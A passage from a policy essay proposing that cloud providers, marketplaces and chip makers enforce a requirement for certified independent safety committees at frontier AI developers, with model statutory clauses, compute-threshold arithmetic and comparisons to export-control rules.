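A procurement law that copied the exchanges' published standards, cure periods and outside hearing panels would limit abuse. Anthropic got three days to accept a new contract term and learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

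A procurement statute could list the permitted grounds for exclusion and give a developer perhaps 30 days to correct a committee breach. Judges from outside the purchasing agency could then hear any dispute, much as the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals hears contract disputes with most civilian agencies. The agency should be able to stop using a model immediately over a real security concern, because soldiers cannot wait for a hearing. But it should not be able to bar the developer from other agencies' contracts, or from contractors' unrelated business, until the judges have ruled.

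Fair procedure would not have settled the underlying dispute, however. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule was in writing and applied to every AI contract, so a panel that enforced published standards might have enforced that one against Anthropic. Congress would have to specify in law what the committee standard requires and bar agencies from making a developer override its committee as a condition of sale. It should also have an office that does not buy the models, such as CAISI in the Commerce Department, certify the committees. A president could still pressure that office, but the Pentagon would no longer judge the safeguards it wants removed.

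## Cloud access and chips: computing suppliers as gatekeepers

A developer can turn down government contracts, but it cannot train a frontier model without at least tens of thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies can supply them on that scale. Congress could order those companies to refuse to supply any developer that lacks an independent safety committee, much as it made the exchanges refuse to list companies with defective audit committees.

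### Why computing power resembles a listing

Anthropic has committed to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Together, these commitments are about a third of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments that Mowshowitz counted. Anthropic also buys capacity in two clusters from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs through May 2029, which either side can cancel.

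Computing power is like a stock exchange listing in that a company needs it, buys it from a handful of suppliers, and can lose it. Cloud providers already cut off customers who don't pay. A supplier can also act earlier than an exchange, because refusing to support a training run may prevent the model from ever being built.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It pointed out that banks must already verify their customers' identities and stop illicit payments, and that airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. Cloud providers could secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by withholding computing power. For example, a law could bar a provider from supplying computing power for a very large training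 run until the developer proved it had notified the government or obtained approval. Having a certified safety committee could be another condition.

Later proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require providers to deny computing power above a threshold to any customer they had not verified, and would let regulators inspect the providers' records and systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers extending the providers' duties to cover running models as well as training them.

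### A cloud version of Rule 10A-3

A statute could apply the method of Rule 10A-3 to cloud providers like this:

- (a)(1): The Commerce Department must direct every covered provider to refuse any training run above 10²⁶ operations to a developer without a certified safety committee. A provider is covered if it has enough chips to complete such a run within a year.
- (a)(2): Computing power that a company supplies to itself or an affiliate counts too.
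- (a)(3): The department certifies committees and keeps a public register of them. If a committee stops complying, the developer gets written notice and 30 days to correct the breach. It may continue a run already under way but may not start another. A developer that released a model against its committee's decision gets no time to cure.
- (a)(4): A provider must tell the department when an uncertified customer reaches half the threshold, and whenever it refuses a run.
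- (a)(5): A provider must keep running the developer's existing models for users unless the department orders otherwise.
- (b): The committee must meet the standards in the exchange version of the clause. In addition, no member may work for a company that supplies the developer with chips or computing power.
- (c): The department inspects providers' records and can fine a provider that supplies a run it should have refused.

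The threshold is the same as in the July FRONTIER Act. When the cure period ends, the provider would stop the training run but keep a copy of the partly trained model. Developers routinely save such copies in case of hardware failures, so a company that replaced its director could resume training and would lose little besides time.

A provider would have much less discretion than an exchange. Nasdaq decides whether a company's audit committee complies, but under this clause Amazon would only look up a certificate. This limit is deliberate, because Amazon has no particular ability to judge Anthropic's directors.

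A cloud provider can physically prevent a violation, whereas an agency might learn of an unlicensed training run only after it had finished. This is the reason to involve the provider even though the Commerce Department, if it certifies the committee, could simply license the developer. The cloud rule is therefore more a way of enforcing a license than an alternative to one.

### What the provider could see

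Cloud providers measure customers' chip use for billing, so Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably recognize a large training run without reading the customer's code or data.

| Question | What the provider could use | Could it tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Identity and ownership documents, payments | Probably |
| Is the customer training a large model? | Number of chips and patterns of use | Probably |
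| How much computing has it used? | Billing and usage logs | Yes |
| Does it have a certified committee? | The department's register | Yes |
| Did it run the safety tests it reported? | Its code and data | Not without access to them |
| Which model is it running for users? | Its code and data | Not without access to them |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out how providers would do the accounting. They would multiply each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds, and the number of chips. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40 percent of peak speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

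10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The run would cross the threshold on the 29th day. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers report each customer's total twice a year. These reports are useful for checking the accounts but could come months too late to stop this run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The warning in (a)(4) would go out on the 15th day.

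A developer could try to avoid the threshold by splitting the run among providers. If it divided this run equally among four, each would record about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and have no reason to refuse the work. All four would still send the half-threshold warning, and the department could add up the totals. With seven providers, none would reach half the threshold, so the department would need regular usage reports or a system for providers to share information.

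*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that splitting a training run across sites has become easier because newer methods need less communication between them. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a fairly small language model, over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a frontier-scale data center is too large and uses too much power to hide, but that developers may become able to spread the work over many smaller sites.

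Secret training is a smaller problem for a committee requirement than for rules aimed at criminals or hostile governments. A company with thousands of employees and audited accounts would find it hard to hide the training of its main product just to avoid appointing three independent directors.

Privacy is another common objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument that customer checks by cloud providers would conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answered that only a few companies train frontier models and privacy laws mainly protect individuals. Their answer works for counting chips and checking certificates, but it would be weaker if the government also wanted providers to monitor what customers do with a model.

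### The nearest existing rules

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The proposal would also have let the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), prohibit or restrict service to foreign customers involved in cyberattacks, according to *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024). BIS compared the identity checks to those in other industries.

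The proposal would not have covered American developers, and no final rule appears to have followed. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025. It had relied partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The second rule is in force. BIS had advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country. Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*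 (2026).

The new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. BIS issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

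"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Linked data centers count together. By a rough calculation, about 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips would reach this threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold would be far too low for a rule about frontier developers.

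| Rule | Customers covered | What the supplier verifies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers | Identity, and whether the customer is training a large model | A report to Commerce, which could restrict service |
| November 2026 rule | Companies based in, or owned from, embargoed countries or Macau | Headquarters, ownership and the amount of computing power | The supplier needs a license |
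| Model clause | Any frontier developer, including the provider itself | A committee certificate and the amount of computing used | The provider refuses the run |

The November rule's due diligence requirement is worth copying. Suppliers must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including the customers' owners (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). US export law also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. No comparable rule applies to a chief executive who signs the NYSE's yearly certificate without checking for breaches.

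However, Commerce could not easily extend the rule to cover safety committees. It based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, not how an American company governs itself while training models at home. Congress would probably have to pass a new statute.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

A stock exchange earns well under $1 million a year in listing fees from each company it polices, while the cloud providers have far more money at stake with each customer.

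| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Competing AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Small minority | At least $44.9 billion | MAI |
| SpaceX | None known | $1.25 billion a month | Grok |

Amazon and Google's combined 28 percent stake in Anthropic is close to what Anthropic's filing projected, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the valuation investors gave Anthropic in May, that stake would be worth about $270 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI has similar ties to Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI also committed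 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a safety committee delayed a model, Anthropic could therefore lose funding as well as sales, and the supplier that had set the targets would also enforce the committee rule.

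A supplier might also be too harsh on a customer. SpaceX could gain if Anthropic missed a training run, because its own models compete with Claude. Google has reasons to be either lenient or harsh. These conflicts of interest are the main argument for having the government certify committees, since a provider that only checks a register has little opportunity to favor or harm a customer. The provider could still misreport how much computing a customer used, so the fines in (c) would have to exceed what it could earn from a run.

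Congress would also have to decide who pays for the idle chips. Sean explains that Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as suppliers deliver that capacity. A supplier that had to refuse a run might therefore lose the revenue. If the statute made the developer keep paying, the supplier would lose much less by obeying the law, and the developer would have a strong reason to fix its committee. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs for about ten years and averages roughly $30 million a day, thirty times the July FRONTIER Act's largest daily fine for transparency breaches.

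### Developers with their own data centers

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX own large data centers, so they can train models without an outside supplier's permission. Heim and colleagues anticipated this and argued that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". Clause (a)(2) follows them, but it would make Google responsible for denying computing to itself. With no separate gatekeeper, the Commerce Department would have to regulate the company directly, by inspecting the logs itself or sending in outside auditors. It could also monitor electricity use, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

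The rule would therefore work best against Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely heavily on other companies' data centers. That is somewhat unfortunate, because both already have independent bodies with some say over safety.

### Stopping a release

A cloud provider has the most leverage before training, but the committee's most important decision, whether to release the model, comes afterward. If the committee votes against release, the chief executive can still release the model on chips the company already rents. Running one copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, and the provider cannot block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

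The cloud provider could close the developer's account, but that would also cut off hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses its older models. Clause (a)(5) is meant to prevent this. The developer would instead lose its next training run, which is a serious penalty for a company racing its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using its models to build better ones, and the company's prospectus warns that it will fall behind its rivals if that plan fails.

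Cloud marketplaces offer a more direct way to control a release. Amazon sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock service, and it has to know which model it is adding. Congress could require a marketplace to see a record of the committee's approval before offering a new frontier model. Offering a model on a marketplace is more like listing a stock on an exchange than renting out chips is. Marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A developer without approval could still sell the model directly, but it would lose a lot of business.

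Computing suppliers can't act as gatekeepers for a model once its developer has published the weights. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete, because people can run the models elsewhere. It adds that checking customers who run models is harder than checking those who train them, since the provider would have to deal with huge numbers of small, automated requests.

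### Going to the chip makers

Even developers with their own data centers need chips, so Congress could place the duty on chip makers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. A developer without a certified committee would then be unable to expand.

A cloud provider could stop a developer's training run the same day the developer dismissed its committee, but a chip maker loses control of its chips once it sells them. A developer that dismissed its committee a month after a delivery could keep using those chips for years. The threat of being refused more chips would still matter to companies that need new ones every year, as all the leading developers do.

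Chip makers also have conflicts of interest. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have ended up in China. Rijo reports that Broadcom has financed Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes. Broadcom would therefore be policing a company that owes it money.

An export rule from January 2026 relies less on the seller's word. The text in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment of covered chips, and requires the buyer to screen remote users. According to PolicyRisk, the laboratory may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. A law on safety committees could have similarly independent auditors check the providers' usage logs.

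### Applying the six tests

| Test | Cloud providers | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs what the gatekeeper controls | Mostly pass: training needs huge clusters, but some developers own theirs | Pass: every developer needs new chips |
| The firm cannot easily go elsewhere | Partly pass: it can build its own data center or split a run | Mostly pass: few companies make advanced chips, but some developers design their own |
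| The gatekeeper can check compliance cheaply | Mostly pass: it reads a register and its own logs, but cannot judge a model | Partly pass: it can read the register, but loses sight of chips after a sale |
| The firm can cure a breach | Pass: it replaces a director and resumes training | Pass: it replaces a director and resumes buying |
| The sanction is credible | Mostly pass: refusing one run leaves users alone, but may cost the provider money | Partly pass: refusing a sale is simple, but does nothing about chips already delivered |
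| Someone supervises the gatekeeper | Partly pass: Commerce would need staff to inspect providers | Partly pass: Commerce already polices exports, but not domestic sales |

Cloud providers do better than the exchanges on the fifth test. Refusing a training run hurts a company's leaders more directly than delisting does, and it doesn't take $82 billion from shareholders in a day. But the providers have worse conflicts of interest, which is why the clause leaves so little to their judgment.

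A developer could also try to rent computing power abroad. The November rule covers American chips in foreign data centers and applies again when someone transfers them or changes their use, so Congress could attach a committee condition to the same chips. That condition would not apply to a Chinese developer that trained on Chinese chips.
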